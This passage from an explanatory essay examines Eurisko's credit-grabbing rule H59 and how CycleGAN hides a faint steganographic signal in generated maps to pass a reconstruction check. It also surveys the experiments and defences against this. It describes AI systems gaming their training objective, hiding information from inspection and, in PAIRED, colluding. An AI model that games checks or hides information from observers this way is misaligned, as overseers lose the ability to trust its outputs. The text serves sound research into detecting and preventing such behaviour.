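Researchers were already arguing in 1984 about how far to trust Lenat's descriptions of his programs. That year, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of AM, Eurisko's predecessor, objecting that Lenat's accounts left the program's actual methods unclear and sometimes contradicted one another. The blog post *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes part of the problem to Lenat's use of informal pseudocode to describe AM, which led later critics to misunderstand it.

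Lenat and John Seely Brown answered in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM had made its discoveries by altering short pieces of Lisp code that defined mathematical concepts. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that the altered code often defined another meaningful concept. Heuristics are not closely related to Lisp in this way, so altering their code almost always produced something useless. This was a considerable concession, because they were attributing much of AM's success to the language Lenat had written it in.

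The logs support the claim about heuristics. Fifteen of H1's 42 copies differed from it only in wording or printed messages. One edit reduced a sentence explaining the rule to "the results of performing THEN consider specializations f". Nearly all the later copies still had no recorded applications when Eurisko came back to them. By then Lenat had divided heuristics into small slots so that edits would work better.

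In the 1980s, Kenneth Haase built a new program, Cyrano, modelled on Eurisko. He described such programs as searches that keep changing the space they search, because each new concept creates further concepts to explore. The starting concepts and the rules for forming new ones are therefore very important, and people supply both. Haase could use Cyrano to test Lenat's general method, but not to find out what Eurisko had done in 1981.

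The logs show that people were involved in the runs, at least in March. On 20 March, Eurisko got stuck in a function that checked a list for repeats, because Lenat had left out the condition for stopping at the end of the list. He interrupted the program, added the condition and forced the function to return an answer. Nine days later, a run broke off just after the program prompted its user about whether to create a unit called H3-1-3. These were debugging sessions, so they are poor evidence of how well Eurisko ran overnight that summer. But they make it harder to read "discovered by Eurisko" as meaning that nobody intervened.

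Machine-made rules seem to have been new when the many copies of H1 appeared. About six months earlier, in September 1980, Lenat had told a colleague that the next step was to get some rules "automatically produced by EURISKO!" (Lenat, 1982, *Work for RLL stuff*, a file of saved messages).

Most of these doubts concern the claimed discoveries. Whether AM really discovered prime numbers depends on how much of the idea was already in its starting concepts, and on whether a person recognised a familiar concept in the output. Nobody claims that H59 discovered anything, so it doesn't raise this problem. Its story requires only that the rule put its name in certain records and that its rating rose.

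Two of the doubts affect H59. The first is Ritchie and Hanna's complaint about Lenat's accounts, since he described the rule in one paragraph and never printed it. The second is that he habitually edited rules and ratings by hand, so it is unclear how H59 came to exist. If he wrote or repaired part of it, the rule still captured credit, but it would be weaker evidence that Eurisko could find such a strategy by itself.

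## The experiments that found CycleGAN's hidden signal

Anyone can retrain CycleGAN and experiment on it, so the evidence for its hidden signal is much better than the evidence for H59. Chu and colleagues altered the maps that the network made from aerial photographs and watched how the photographs it rebuilt from them changed. Random changes too faint to see ruined the reconstruction. They could also make the network produce whatever photograph they wanted by choosing the faint changes deliberately.

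### Learning from unmatched images

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed CycleGAN to learn from two separate collections of images, such as photographs and maps. Nothing in the data records which map belongs to which photograph. The more obvious way to teach a network to turn photographs into maps is to give it many photographs, each with its correct map. But such pairs can be expensive to collect, and for some tasks they don't exist. For example, nobody has colour photographs of what Monet saw as he painted.

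F is again the generator that turns a photograph x into a map, and G the one that turns a map y into a photograph. (Zhu and colleagues used the two letters the other way round. The usage here follows Chu and colleagues.)

The discriminator for maps, D, gives every map a score close to 1 if it looks real and close to 0 if it looks generated. The adversarial loss is

E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(F(x)))],

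where E means the average over the training images. D's training makes this quantity as large as possible, by raising the scores of real maps and lowering those of generated ones. F's training makes it as small as possible, and F can affect it only by producing maps that D scores as real. A second discriminator does the same job for G's photographs. In practice, Zhu and colleagues used squared differences instead of logarithms, because training was then more stable.

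This loss makes F's output look like maps, but it doesn't make the maps correct. F could turn a photograph of Brooklyn into a realistic map of Queens, or produce the same realistic map every time. Zhu and colleagues saw the second failure when they trained a network on street scenes with the adversarial losses alone. The network was meant to turn photographs into label maps, in which colours mark road, cars, trees and so on, but it produced the same label map for every photograph. It still got 53 per cent of pixels right, presumably because most street scenes have a similar layout.

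The cycle-consistency loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖, is meant to tie each map to its own photograph. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding colour values. Zhu and colleagues likened the round trip to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original. They multiplied the cycle-consistency loss by ten and added it to the two adversarial losses.

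The network labelled 58 per cent of pixels correctly when trained with all the losses, and its average accuracy per category doubled from 11 to 22 per cent. It labelled 10 per cent of pixels correctly when trained with the cycle-consistency loss alone, and its output did not look like label maps.

Even together, the losses test only whether F's output looks right and whether G can undo what F did. CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. If F always swaps them and G always swaps them back, the round trip returns the original photograph, and the cycle-consistency loss is no higher than it would be for correct labels.

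### Why a map cannot hold a photograph

Zhu and colleagues assumed that F and G should be exact inverses, with one map for each photograph and one photograph for each map. Aerial photographs and street maps cannot meet that condition because many different photographs fit the same map.

Suppose that a point on a roof is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and that the map looks the same in both cases. G then receives the same input both times and has to give the same answer, some value g between 0 and 1. Its average error is

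½(g − 0) + ½(1 − g) = ½,

whatever g is. More training cannot reduce this error while the two maps are identical. But if F makes the maps differ very slightly, and G responds to the difference, the error can fall to zero.

Chu and colleagues described the mismatch in terms of entropy, a measure of the information needed to specify one item from a collection. Aerial photographs have more entropy than maps.

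CycleGAN's reconstructions were therefore too good, and Zhu and colleagues' own results showed signs of this. The current text of their paper notes that rebuilt images were often close to the originals, even for maps and photographs, where one side is much more varied than the other. In *CycleGAN Discussion*, an online forum thread, a reader asked about one of the paper's figures, which included a small park with a lawn enclosed by trees. The park became a plain grey area on the generated map, which the reader thought a person would take for concrete, yet G rebuilt the park, including its trees.

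### Dots on a grey roof

Chu and colleagues presented their explanation in a short paper at "Machine Deception", a workshop at the 2017 NIPS conference on machine learning. They had trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, and then gave it a photograph that was not in the training set. They used a new photograph because the network might have memorised its training photographs, and G would then have needed only a small clue in the map to reproduce the right one.

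The new photograph included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. On the generated map, that area looked solid grey, but the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places. Chu and colleagues saw the same effect with nearly every photograph they tried. They also saw it after training CycleGAN on other kinds of images, though they did not name these datasets and gave measurements only for the maps.

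"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" reports that zooming in on the apparently solid areas of a generated map showed a surprising amount of variation. Adaptive histogram equalization, which increases contrast separately in each small region of an image, revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

This technique also exaggerates ordinary noise in plain areas, so the pattern alone would have meant little. Chu and colleagues therefore applied the technique to a real map from the training set. The pattern was missing there, which showed that F was adding it. The pattern could still have been a harmless by-product of how the network generates images, so they also had to find out whether G used it.

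### Adding noise to the map

If G depended on the fine pattern, disturbing the pattern should change the rebuilt photograph. Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the generated maps and measured the change as

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖.

G(F(x)) is the photograph rebuilt from the clean map, and G(F(x) + z) is the one rebuilt from the noisy map. V is the average difference between them, which the researchers estimated using 50 photographs. If G ignored the noise, V would be zero. Since the photograph rebuilt from the clean map was almost identical to the original, a large V means the noise also moved the reconstruction away from the original.

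They varied the noise's amplitude and spatial correlation. The amplitude, ε, is the standard deviation of the random changes, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a colour value. The spatial correlation, σ, determines how smooth the noise is. At σ = 0, every pixel changes independently, which looks like static on an old television. As σ increases, nearby pixels change together, and the noise looks like soft blotches.

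With independent noise, V was already close to its maximum when ε reached 3/256, or about 0.01. This is a change of about three of the 256 levels that ordinary image files use for each colour value, which Chu and colleagues considered imperceptible. Stronger noise made little further difference, presumably because there was little hidden detail left to destroy. The vertical axis of their graph ends at 0.14, so if the curve comes anywhere near the top, G turned a disturbance of 0.01 in the map into a much larger one in the photograph.

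Next, they kept ε at 0.01 and made the noise smoother. V fell almost to its minimum once σ reached 2. Blotches of the same strength as the static therefore did very little damage, so G was responding to small differences between neighbouring pixels and hardly at all to slight changes of colour across a wider area. From the two results, Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph is in a "high-frequency, low-amplitude signal", meaning a pattern that changes quickly from one pixel to the next, but only by small amounts.

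The experiment located the fine details of the photograph, but it could not measure how much of the overall layout G took from the streets and parks drawn on the map. Their colours differ by far more than three levels, so noise this weak, smooth or grainy, could not have hidden a street. The result therefore does not show that G ignored these visible features.

Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG reduces file size by discarding information, much of it fine detail that people hardly notice, so this result fits the noise results. Chu and colleagues reported it in one sentence and didn't say how strongly they compressed the maps.

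### Adding trees

Random noise showed that G was sensitive to the fine pattern. Another experiment tested whether specific changes in the pattern corresponded to specific things in the photograph. Chu and colleagues took an aerial photograph x with a grass field and edited in a tree, which gave them a second photograph, x′. They then put a tree in a different place on the field to make a third, x″. F translated all three into maps, and subtracting the original map gave the changes due to each tree:

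Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x) and Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x).

Finally, they added both changes to the original map and passed the result to G. The rebuilt photograph had both trees and nothing unexpected, although F had never received a photograph with both.

One explanation is that the changes were so small that G responded to them approximately linearly. For small changes, a smooth function behaves almost like a straight line, and the effects of separate changes add up:

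G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + (effect of Δ′) + (effect of Δ″).

Chu and colleagues checked this by adding a fraction of Δ′ or Δ″ at a time, and G's output changed roughly in proportion. Random noise of a few levels had ruined G's output, yet G responded in an orderly way to the changes F made. This is hard to explain if the fine pattern was a by-product that G had learned to tolerate.

However, the pattern's effect evidently depended on the rest of the map, so the encoding was not a simple code in which a certain pattern always means "tree". When the researchers added Δ′ to the map of an entirely different place, G did not necessarily draw a tree, and sometimes it produced visual errors.

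Δ′ also extended far beyond the tree's location. Chu and colleagues did not explain why, but one possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues' generators use instance normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using their average and spread over the whole image. An edit in one corner can therefore slightly change the output everywhere. G still drew the tree after Chu and colleagues masked out the distant changes, so these changes seem to have been unnecessary for rebuilding it.

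### Any photograph from almost any map

The trees came from changes that F had made. Chu and colleagues also made changes without F, to find out how much control a faint pattern could have over G. They chose a target photograph x* and looked for a map y* that would make G produce it:

y* = the map y that minimises ‖G(y) − x*‖.

They started from an ordinary map, y₀, and used gradient descent to change its pixels a little at a time, bringing G's output closer to the target. Gradient descent normally trains a network by adjusting its weights, but here the weights stayed fixed.

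The method worked from almost any starting map. The finished map looked the same as the starting map, but G turned it into the chosen photograph. In the paper's illustration, G produces the same photograph from two different maps. G could therefore take a map of one neighbourhood and produce a picture of another.

This is a variant of a known weakness of neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small to see can make a network misclassify an image, and they called such altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a picture of a panda but misclassifies an altered copy that a person can't tell from the original. Chu and colleagues' crafted maps went beyond causing an error and made G produce an entire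 image of the researchers' choosing.

The comparison with adversarial examples also helps explain the JPEG result. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that compressing adversarial images often restored much of a classifier's accuracy when the alterations were small. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributed the improvement mainly to the loss of high-frequency content. Compression thus removes the pattern that misleads a classifier, but it harms CycleGAN because the network needs its hidden pattern to reconstruct the original image.

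### Training as an attack

The search for a crafted map closely resembles part of CycleGAN's training. The researchers looked for a map y that minimised ‖G(y) − x*‖, while training adjusts the networks F and G to minimise ‖G(F(x)) − x‖. In both cases, the goal is a map that makes G output a particular photograph. Chu and colleagues therefore described training as a continual adversarial attack on G, with F learning to make the adversarial maps.

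The researchers' success with crafted maps did not by itself prove that F could make them, because F's task is harder. The researchers could adjust one map for one photograph over many small steps, but F has to produce a suitable map for any photograph in a single pass. Chu and colleagues called it "nearly certain" that training pushed F to make such maps, and the dots on the roof are more direct evidence that it did.

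The attack is also unusual because training makes its target more vulnerable. An ordinary classifier's weights are either fixed or trained to resist attack, whereas CycleGAN's training also makes G better at reading F's maps. Chu and colleagues wrote that G "may actually be seen as cooperating". In support, they reported that they needed smaller and smaller alterations to craft a convincing map as training went on.

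Cooperation would explain G's greater sensitivity, but there could be another cause. Training a similar network without the cycle-consistency loss, to see whether it became equally sensitive, would have helped test this, but Chu and colleagues reported no such comparison. They pointed instead to variational autoencoders, another type of network that generates images, where earlier attacks had required noticeable alterations. Those networks differ from CycleGAN in more than the loss, so the contrast is only suggestive.

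*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger word, "collusion". It discusses CycleGAN directly after PAIRED, a system in which one network sets tasks for two others and is supposed to favour neither. When PAIRED's developers tried it on a robot-control problem, the task-setting network made the task easier for the network whose success raised its own reward. CycleGAN's F and G were supposed to work together, because Zhu and colleagues trained them on a common cycle-consistency loss, but it was a surprise that they did so by exchanging information through differences of a few colour levels.

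### How much a faint signal could hold

Chu and colleagues did not measure how much information the signal carried, but simple arithmetic gives a rough upper limit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, each map was 256 pixels wide and 256 high, with three colour values per pixel:

256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values.

Suppose that F can set each of these to any of three neighbouring levels without visibly changing the map. A choice among three states carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of information, a figure that *Deep Learning for Predictive Analytics in Reversible Steganography* (2021) uses for a similar way of hiding data in pixels. The whole map could then carry

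196,608 × 1.585 ÷ 8 ≈ 39,000 bytes,

or about 39 kilobytes. An uncompressed photograph of the same size takes one byte per value, about 197 kilobytes, so the signal could hold about a fifth of that. A fifth may be enough for a close copy. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, which makes photographs easy to compress, and G can take the positions of streets and buildings from the visible map.

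The true amount was probably well below 39 kilobytes, because the calculation ignores noise and assumes that F and G encode and decode perfectly and that the discriminator accepts any combination of levels, even those that look like static. However, the three levels are themselves an assumption. They come from the noise experiment, which measured how much noise it takes to destroy the signal, not how strong the signal is. Differences smaller than one level could also have carried information during training, because the loss formula does not round F's output to 256 levels before it reaches G.

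Networks can learn to hide images with changes of about this size. In *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, from the same 2017 conference, Baluja trained one network to hide a full-colour photograph inside another, and a second network to recover it. When Baluja gave equal weight to hiding and recovery, the colour values of the outer photograph were off by an average of 3.0 levels out of 256, and those of the recovered photograph by 3.2. Baluja estimated the hidden information at roughly 1 to 4 bits per pixel, compared with the limit of about 4.8 calculated above.

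Hiding things in a street map is harder than hiding them in a photograph, because a map is mostly flat colour, where changes are easier to see than in busy areas. So Baluja's results make it plausible that CycleGAN hid a great deal, but they don't show that it hid as much as Baluja's system did. Dharna and colleagues wrote that the generator hides a "full-resolution blueprint" of the photograph in the map, which may be true, but the measurements by Chu and colleagues don't establish it.

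### Which part of training did what

The cycle-consistency loss produced the encoding. It penalised every dot missing from the rebuilt roof, and gradient descent traced the error back through G and the map to F. If a slight texture in F's map happened to vary with the dots, training could strengthen both F's tendency to produce it and G's response to it. Chu and colleagues did not track the signal from its beginnings, so this account of how it started is a guess, but the pressure to encode the dots follows from the loss formula.

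The discriminator kept the signal faint. F could have lowered the cycle-consistency loss just as well by drawing the dots on the map in black, but real maps don't have dots on their roofs, so the discriminator would have learned to reject such maps. Zhu and colleagues' street-scene experiment supports this explanation, because without discriminators the output no longer resembled label maps.

The relative weight of the losses probably mattered too. Suppose the cycle-consistency loss is the average error over colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. This loss is multiplied by ten, so reducing the average error by 0.1 lowers the total loss by 1. If the adversarial loss uses squared differences, raising the discriminator's score for a map from 0 to 1 also lowers the total loss by 1. On these assumptions, F could gain as much from slightly better reconstruction as from turning an obvious fake into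 a perfect map, and hiding a faint signal in the map let it make both gains.

Baluja's networks faced a similar pair of demands, except that Baluja had chosen them in order to hide images. The loss was

‖c − c′‖ + β‖s − s′‖,

where c is the outer image, s is the secret one, the primes mark the versions that came out of the networks, and β sets the importance of recovering the secret. When β rose from 1 to 1.25, the error in the secret image fell from 3.2 to 2.8 levels, but the error in the outer image rose from 3.0 to 6.4. CycleGAN's multiplier of ten has the same role as β, so a larger multiplier might give a stronger and more visible signal. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues reported testing this.

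CycleGAN's discriminator was also a weaker check on hidden changes than Baluja's first term, which compared the altered image with the original value by value and so registered every change. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) pointed out that the discriminator never receives a real and a generated image of the same content. It had to judge whether a grey roof with a faint texture could be a real map, without a real map of that roof for comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' version, it did so from overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels. The discriminator is also a neural network, so it may be vulnerable to adversarial patterns itself, and the 2019 paper described the hidden signal as an attack on both the discriminator and the opposite generator.

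They found signs of a hidden signal even when CycleGAN translated images of one actor into images of another performing the same actions. Each image in this task has a single correct counterpart, which complicates the explanation based on entropy. The map's lack of room for detail makes a hidden signal especially useful, but the cycle-consistency loss may encourage one whenever F and G can pass details through a faint pattern more easily than they can learn the correct translation.

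The hidden signal also required an undisturbed connection between the two generators. During training, F's map went straight to G without compression or added noise, so training did not penalize the use of a signal that three levels of static could destroy. Several later attempts to remove the signal disturbed the map as it passed from F to G.

### What people would notice

Chu and colleagues described the signal as "nearly imperceptible", but they did not show the maps to viewers and ask what they noticed. TechCrunch and the Daily Mail went further, saying in headlines collected by UnHerd (2019) that an AI had hidden data from its creators. CycleGAN's creators, Zhu and colleagues, took no part in the experiments, and Chu and colleagues found the pattern by zooming in.

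Zhu and colleagues had tested whether people could tell CycleGAN's maps from real ones. They recruited 25 people online and showed them pairs of maps, one real and one generated. After ten practice rounds with feedback, each person tried to pick the real map in 40 more pairs. They chose the generated map 23 per cent of the time. Guessing would have produced a figure of about 50 per cent, so most generated maps did not pass for real ones in a direct comparison.

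The viewers did not have to say how they recognized the generated maps. They may have noticed badly drawn streets, the fine texture or something else. Zhu and colleagues trained their network for 200 passes through the images, while Chu and colleagues used 500, so the signals may have differed in strength. To test whether people can see the signal, researchers could show them a generated map next to a copy smoothed slightly to remove the fine pattern, and ask whether they see any difference.

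## What happened when researchers blocked or used the hidden signal

If CycleGAN hides details in a map because the map has no room to show them, passing those details along separately should make the hidden signal unnecessary. Experiments since 2018 support this, but they also found hidden signals in outputs that had room for everything they were meant to show, so lack of room is not the only cause.

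Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside the three for colour, to hold the details that a map leaves out. They expected this would also make the system harder to attack, since G would no longer need to amplify tiny differences. They also suggested that preventing CycleGAN from hiding information might force it to learn more meaningful translations, but later evidence has supported this suggestion less than the first.

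### A separate place for the details

In *Augmented CycleGAN*, Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) built something close to the fourth channel. They trained networks to translate between photographs and edge drawings of almost 50,000 shoes, with no record of which drawing belonged to which photograph. A line drawing has no colour, so it can't determine the photograph, just as a street map can't determine an aerial view.

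Their system made a drawing d from a shoe photograph s, and an extra network E then wrote a short code c, a list of numbers describing what the drawing had left out. The return trip used both:

d = F(s, r), c = E(s, d), s′ = G(d, c).

Here s′ is the rebuilt photograph and r is a list of random numbers that lets F draw one shoe in several ways. For comparison, the researchers trained a "Stochastic CycleGAN" with the same generators but without E. Its G received fresh random numbers in place of c. Those numbers were unrelated to the shoe, so all of G's information about the shoe had to come from the drawing.

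The Stochastic CycleGAN rebuilt the shoes anyway, including their colours. When the researchers gave it a real line drawing and five different sets of random numbers, it produced five different shoes. When they gave it a drawing it had made from a photograph, it produced the same shoe all five times. Its own drawings therefore contained identifying information about the shoe that real drawings lacked.

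Adding noise to the drawings damaged the augmented system's reconstructions less, as expected if the details are in the code. Almahairi and colleagues concluded that the information was in the codes "instead of being completely hidden" in the drawings. That wording leaves open whether some of it was still hidden.

The comparison is a good test of the explanation, because both systems had an extra input but only the augmented system could use it to carry details of the shoe. The augmented system also translated drawings into shoes more accurately. For 200 test drawings, the researchers searched for the extra input that brought each system's output closest to the true shoe. The average error was 0.070 for the augmented system, 0.079 for the Stochastic CycleGAN, and 0.184 for an ordinary CycleGAN, which can produce only one shoe per drawing. However, the augmented system is more complicated,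 with two extra encoders and two more discriminators to train. The paper gives no separate score for realism.

### Adding noise during training

Bashkirova and colleagues left the details without a legitimate place and disturbed the faint pattern instead. They added random noise z to the map every time it passed from F to G in training, which changed the loss to

‖G(F(x) + z) − x‖.

A pattern weaker than the noise is then of little use to G. The other defence was a "guess discriminator", a network that receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the reconstruction.

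To measure hiding, they replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use. This removes faint variations but keeps the visible streets and buildings. They then calculated

honesty gap = error after replacing the colours − error before.

A large gap means that the reconstruction depended on variations that no real map contains. The researchers called this measure "reconstruction honesty", although a lower value is better. They also measured noise sensitivity by adding increasing amounts of noise to generated maps and totalling the change in the rebuilt photographs.

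The table shows results for aerial photographs and street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In the game task, a label map replaces the street map. Accuracy is the average over categories.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Honesty gap | Noise sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game scenes | Ordinary CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 447 |
| Game scenes | With noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 94 |
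| Game scenes | With guess discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 213 |
| Aerial photographs | Ordinary CycleGAN | 23.3% | 21.8 | 251 |
| Aerial photographs | With noise | 24.2% | 12.3 | 222 |
| Aerial photographs | With guess discriminator | 24.1% | 7.5 | 235 |

Both defences greatly reduced hiding, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. A network that learned from matched pairs reached 40.4 per cent on the game scenes and 30.1 per cent on the aerial photographs, so most of CycleGAN's errors had a cause other than hiding. The benefit was larger when the networks translated images of one actor into images of another, where training with noise cut the squared error from 32.5 to 22.2.

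On the game scenes, some of the reduction in hiding may have come from lower cycle-consistency loss weights rather than from the noise. The researchers used weights of 5 and 3 in the version with noise, compared with 10 in both directions for the ordinary CycleGAN. They reported that lower weights without noise gave unreliable translations. On the aerial photographs, they kept both weights at 10 when they added noise, so the fall from 21.8 to 12.3 is better evidence that noise reduces hiding.

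The guess discriminator is harder to assess because it was used with weights of only 1 and 2 on the aerial photographs, and weights that low reduce the reward for perfect reconstruction by themselves. It also compares only photographs, not the map, so it would have nothing to detect if a hidden signal made the reconstruction perfect. In the game scenes, CycleGAN still hid road markings despite this defence.

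The honesty gap can also be misleading, because a small gap doesn't prove that nothing is hidden. UNIT, another translation system with a cycle-consistency loss, had a gap of only 6.4 on the game scenes, smaller than with either defence, but its noise sensitivity was 362 and its accuracy was 7.5 per cent. A system that already rebuilds images badly may not do much worse when the colours change.

Bashkirova and colleagues used the weakest noise that removed road texture and similar details from the rebuilt images. For both tasks in the table, this was about eight colour levels, compared with the three that had ruined reconstruction for Chu and colleagues. Weaker noise probably failed because the networks learned to make a stronger signal during training.

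### Nuclei that existed only in the labels

In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues encountered the hidden signal while trying to save biologists work. Training a network to find cell nuclei in microscope images normally requires someone to outline each nucleus by hand. The researchers instead drew random ellipses to make a mask, an image showing where nuclei should be, and used CycleGAN to turn it into a realistic microscope image. In principle, this method can produce any number of images whose correct outlines are already known.

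But CycleGAN left out some nuclei. In one severe case, the generated image had a single visible nucleus, yet the other generator rebuilt the whole mask almost perfectly. Contrast enhancement revealed a faint pattern in areas of the generated images that looked empty. A network trained on such images and masks would learn to find nuclei where there are none.

The researchers removed fine detail from the image before it reached the second generator. They used the discrete cosine transform, the basis of JPEG compression, to express the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then deleted the finest half. The discriminator still received the unfiltered image, so the filter did not directly blur the final image.

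They compared this filter with added noise and with a method from *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019). Porav and colleagues were turning daytime driving scenes into night scenes to use as training data. They placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, between the two generators and got better results than with an ordinary CycleGAN.

For each method, Utz and colleagues generated training images, trained a nucleus-finding network on them and tested it on real microscope images. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. Precision is the share of reported nuclei that were real, recall is the share of real nuclei that the network found, and F1 combines the two. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones.

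| CycleGAN version | Precision | Recall | F1 | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% | 110.1 |
| Frequency filter | 94.0% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 96.4 |
| Denoiser | 92.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% | 101.3 |
| Added noise | 87.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% | 104.9 |

The filter raised precision by almost 20 percentage points and lowered recall slightly, as would be expected if the main problem was labels for nuclei that weren't there. When the researchers required a closer match between the outlines, F1 rose from 43.3 to 67.4 per cent with the filter and to 62.4 with the denoiser. Image quality, as measured by FID, did not suffer, but the researchers cautioned that FID relies on a network trained on ordinary photographs and may be a poor measure of quality in microscope images. Adding noise removed the hidden signal, but results varied greatly between runs, probably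 because the noise made training less stable.

Even with the filter blocking the hidden signal, CycleGAN did not draw every nucleus in the original mask. But the rebuilt mask now showed the nuclei that were actually in the image, so the researchers could discard the original mask and use the rebuilt one as the label. The result still fell short of what Chu and colleagues had hoped for, because the translation remained incomplete.

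This case also counts against the idea that CycleGAN hides details only when the output image has no room to show them. A mask is much simpler than a microscope image, and the generator could draw a nucleus for every ellipse. Utz and colleagues pointed to the discriminator, which doesn't penalise a few missing nuclei because the image looks just as realistic without them. The hidden copy of the mask still satisfies the cycle-consistency loss.

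Realistic images may still have lacked room for the masks' information in a looser sense. The random masks held between 1 and 150 nuclei, and if real images seldom had such arrangements, the discriminator would have classified a faithful translation as unrealistic. On a second, more uniform set of microscope images, the researchers observed less hiding, and the filter raised F1 by only 2 points. But this does not explain the hidden signal that Bashkirova and colleagues also found in the one-to-one actor task.

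The microscopy case also shows that a low cycle-consistency loss is weak evidence that the translation worked. The blog post *cyclegan deception* (2019) describes a more extreme failure, in which the generators did not change the style of real images at all but recovered the originals perfectly. The post attributes this to secret codes, but a generator that leaves an image almost unchanged doesn't need a code to recover the original. This example therefore shows only that the loss can be low when the translation has failed.

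### Place names hidden in photographs

Maps can also contain things that photographs lack, such as the names of towns. When CycleGAN turns a map into an aerial photograph and back, it can restore the correct names, although they are not visible in the photograph. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this behaviour to stop networks from adding false names to maps made from photographs. Networks add these names when the real maps in the training data have names on them, because the discriminator learns to treat names as a sign that a map is real. In medical images, the same process can add tumours to scans of healthy people.

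StegoGAN learns which parts of a map, such as names, have no counterpart in a photograph by sending them along a separate route. G, which turns maps into photographs, first converts a map into a grid of internal features. A small network scores each feature from 0 to 1, with higher scores for features that correspond less to anything in a photograph. G makes its photograph from the low-scoring features, while the high-scoring ones go directly to F, which rebuilds the map. Weak noise added to the photograph stops the networks from hiding the names in it.

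During training, F also receives these set-aside features when it makes a map from a real photograph. It can then satisfy the discriminator by including names without inventing them. After training, F works without these features and leaves the names out.

Wu and colleagues trained StegoGAN on 1,000 French aerial photographs and 1,000 maps with place names, then tested it on 900 photographs whose correct maps had no names. StegoGAN matched 74.8 per cent of pixels to within five colour levels, compared with 57.6 per cent for CycleGAN, and its FID (lower is better) was 58.4, compared with 97.5. In a brain-scan test, all the correct outputs were healthy, so any tumour in the output was false. CycleGAN produced 21.9 false tumour pixels per 10,000, compared with 1.1 for StegoGAN.

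With a stricter limit of two colour levels, CycleGAN's score on the French maps dropped from 57.6 to 15.1 per cent, while no other method in the comparison lost more than about ten points. A hidden signal a few levels strong would cause such a drop by pushing many pixels slightly off the correct colour, but so would a slight colour shift across the whole map. The researchers did not investigate the drop.

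The separate route works only if the loss penalizes its use, as StegoGAN's does for each feature it sets aside. When Wu and colleagues removed this penalty in another map experiment, FID rose from 77 to 271. The network could then send every feature by the separate route, whether or not it had a counterpart, and F did not learn to make good maps. The fourth channel that Chu and colleagues proposed would probably need a similar limit. Otherwise it could carry the entire photograph, and the visible map would no longer have to match the photograph.

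Even with the penalty, the system set aside too much. On the French maps, it marked 81 per cent of the pixels in place names, but only 26 per cent of the pixels it marked were place names. It also marked rivers and highways, which vary a lot in appearance. The researchers acknowledged that what counts as having no counterpart is subjective, and that users have to tune the penalty for each task.

They also described an earlier use of hidden signals. In 2020, Christoph Baur and colleagues trained networks to translate healthy brain scans into a simpler kind of image and back. When the team removed the fine detail from the simpler image, errors in the rebuilt scan revealed abnormal structures.

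### Removing the round trip

The most direct remedy is to stop requiring the network to rebuild the original. In 2020, three of CycleGAN's four creators and Richard Zhang published a method called contrastive unpaired translation (CUT). It has no second generator to turn the map back into a photograph. Instead, its loss is low when each small patch of the output resembles the input patch at the same place more than it resembles other patches. This preserves the layout without requiring the network to reproduce every dot on a roof.

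Wu and colleagues also tested CUT. On the French maps it had a better FID than CycleGAN, 68.4 compared with 97.5, but its average pixel error was somewhat larger. On the brain scans it added nearly as many false tumours as CycleGAN, with 17.0 false pixels per 10,000. Without the round trip, there is no reason to hide details for a second generator, but the discriminator still rewards images that contain whatever is common in the training data. Wu and colleagues did not test CUT's output for hidden signals.

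A milder version drops the round-trip requirement only for photographs, so a map must still survive translation into a photograph and back. Bashkirova and colleagues recommended a related compromise, which gives the photograph's reconstruction less weight in the loss.

### What image researchers use now

Researchers still use the ordinary cycle-consistency loss. *Improving atomic force microscopy structure discovery via style-translation* (2025) uses it to make simulated microscope images resemble experimental ones. *Where the Cost Falls* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls CycleGAN a standard building block and examines four additions: a different adversarial loss, a loss based on another network's image features, a mechanism for relating distant parts of an image, and discriminators that work at several scales. These additions are meant to stabilise training and improve the pictures, and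 none disturbs the image passed from one generator to the other.

The remedies are simple to apply. Wu and colleagues listed blurring, compression and noise, and wrote that people often regard the hidden signal as a quirk that is easy to fix. The microscopy results suggest that noise is not such an easy fix, since a CycleGAN with added noise did worse on average than an ordinary one. A fixed filter or denoiser was more reliable, but either would also remove fine detail that a translation legitimately needs. Utz and colleagues could accept that loss because a mask has no fine texture to rebuild.

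### Reconstruction through text

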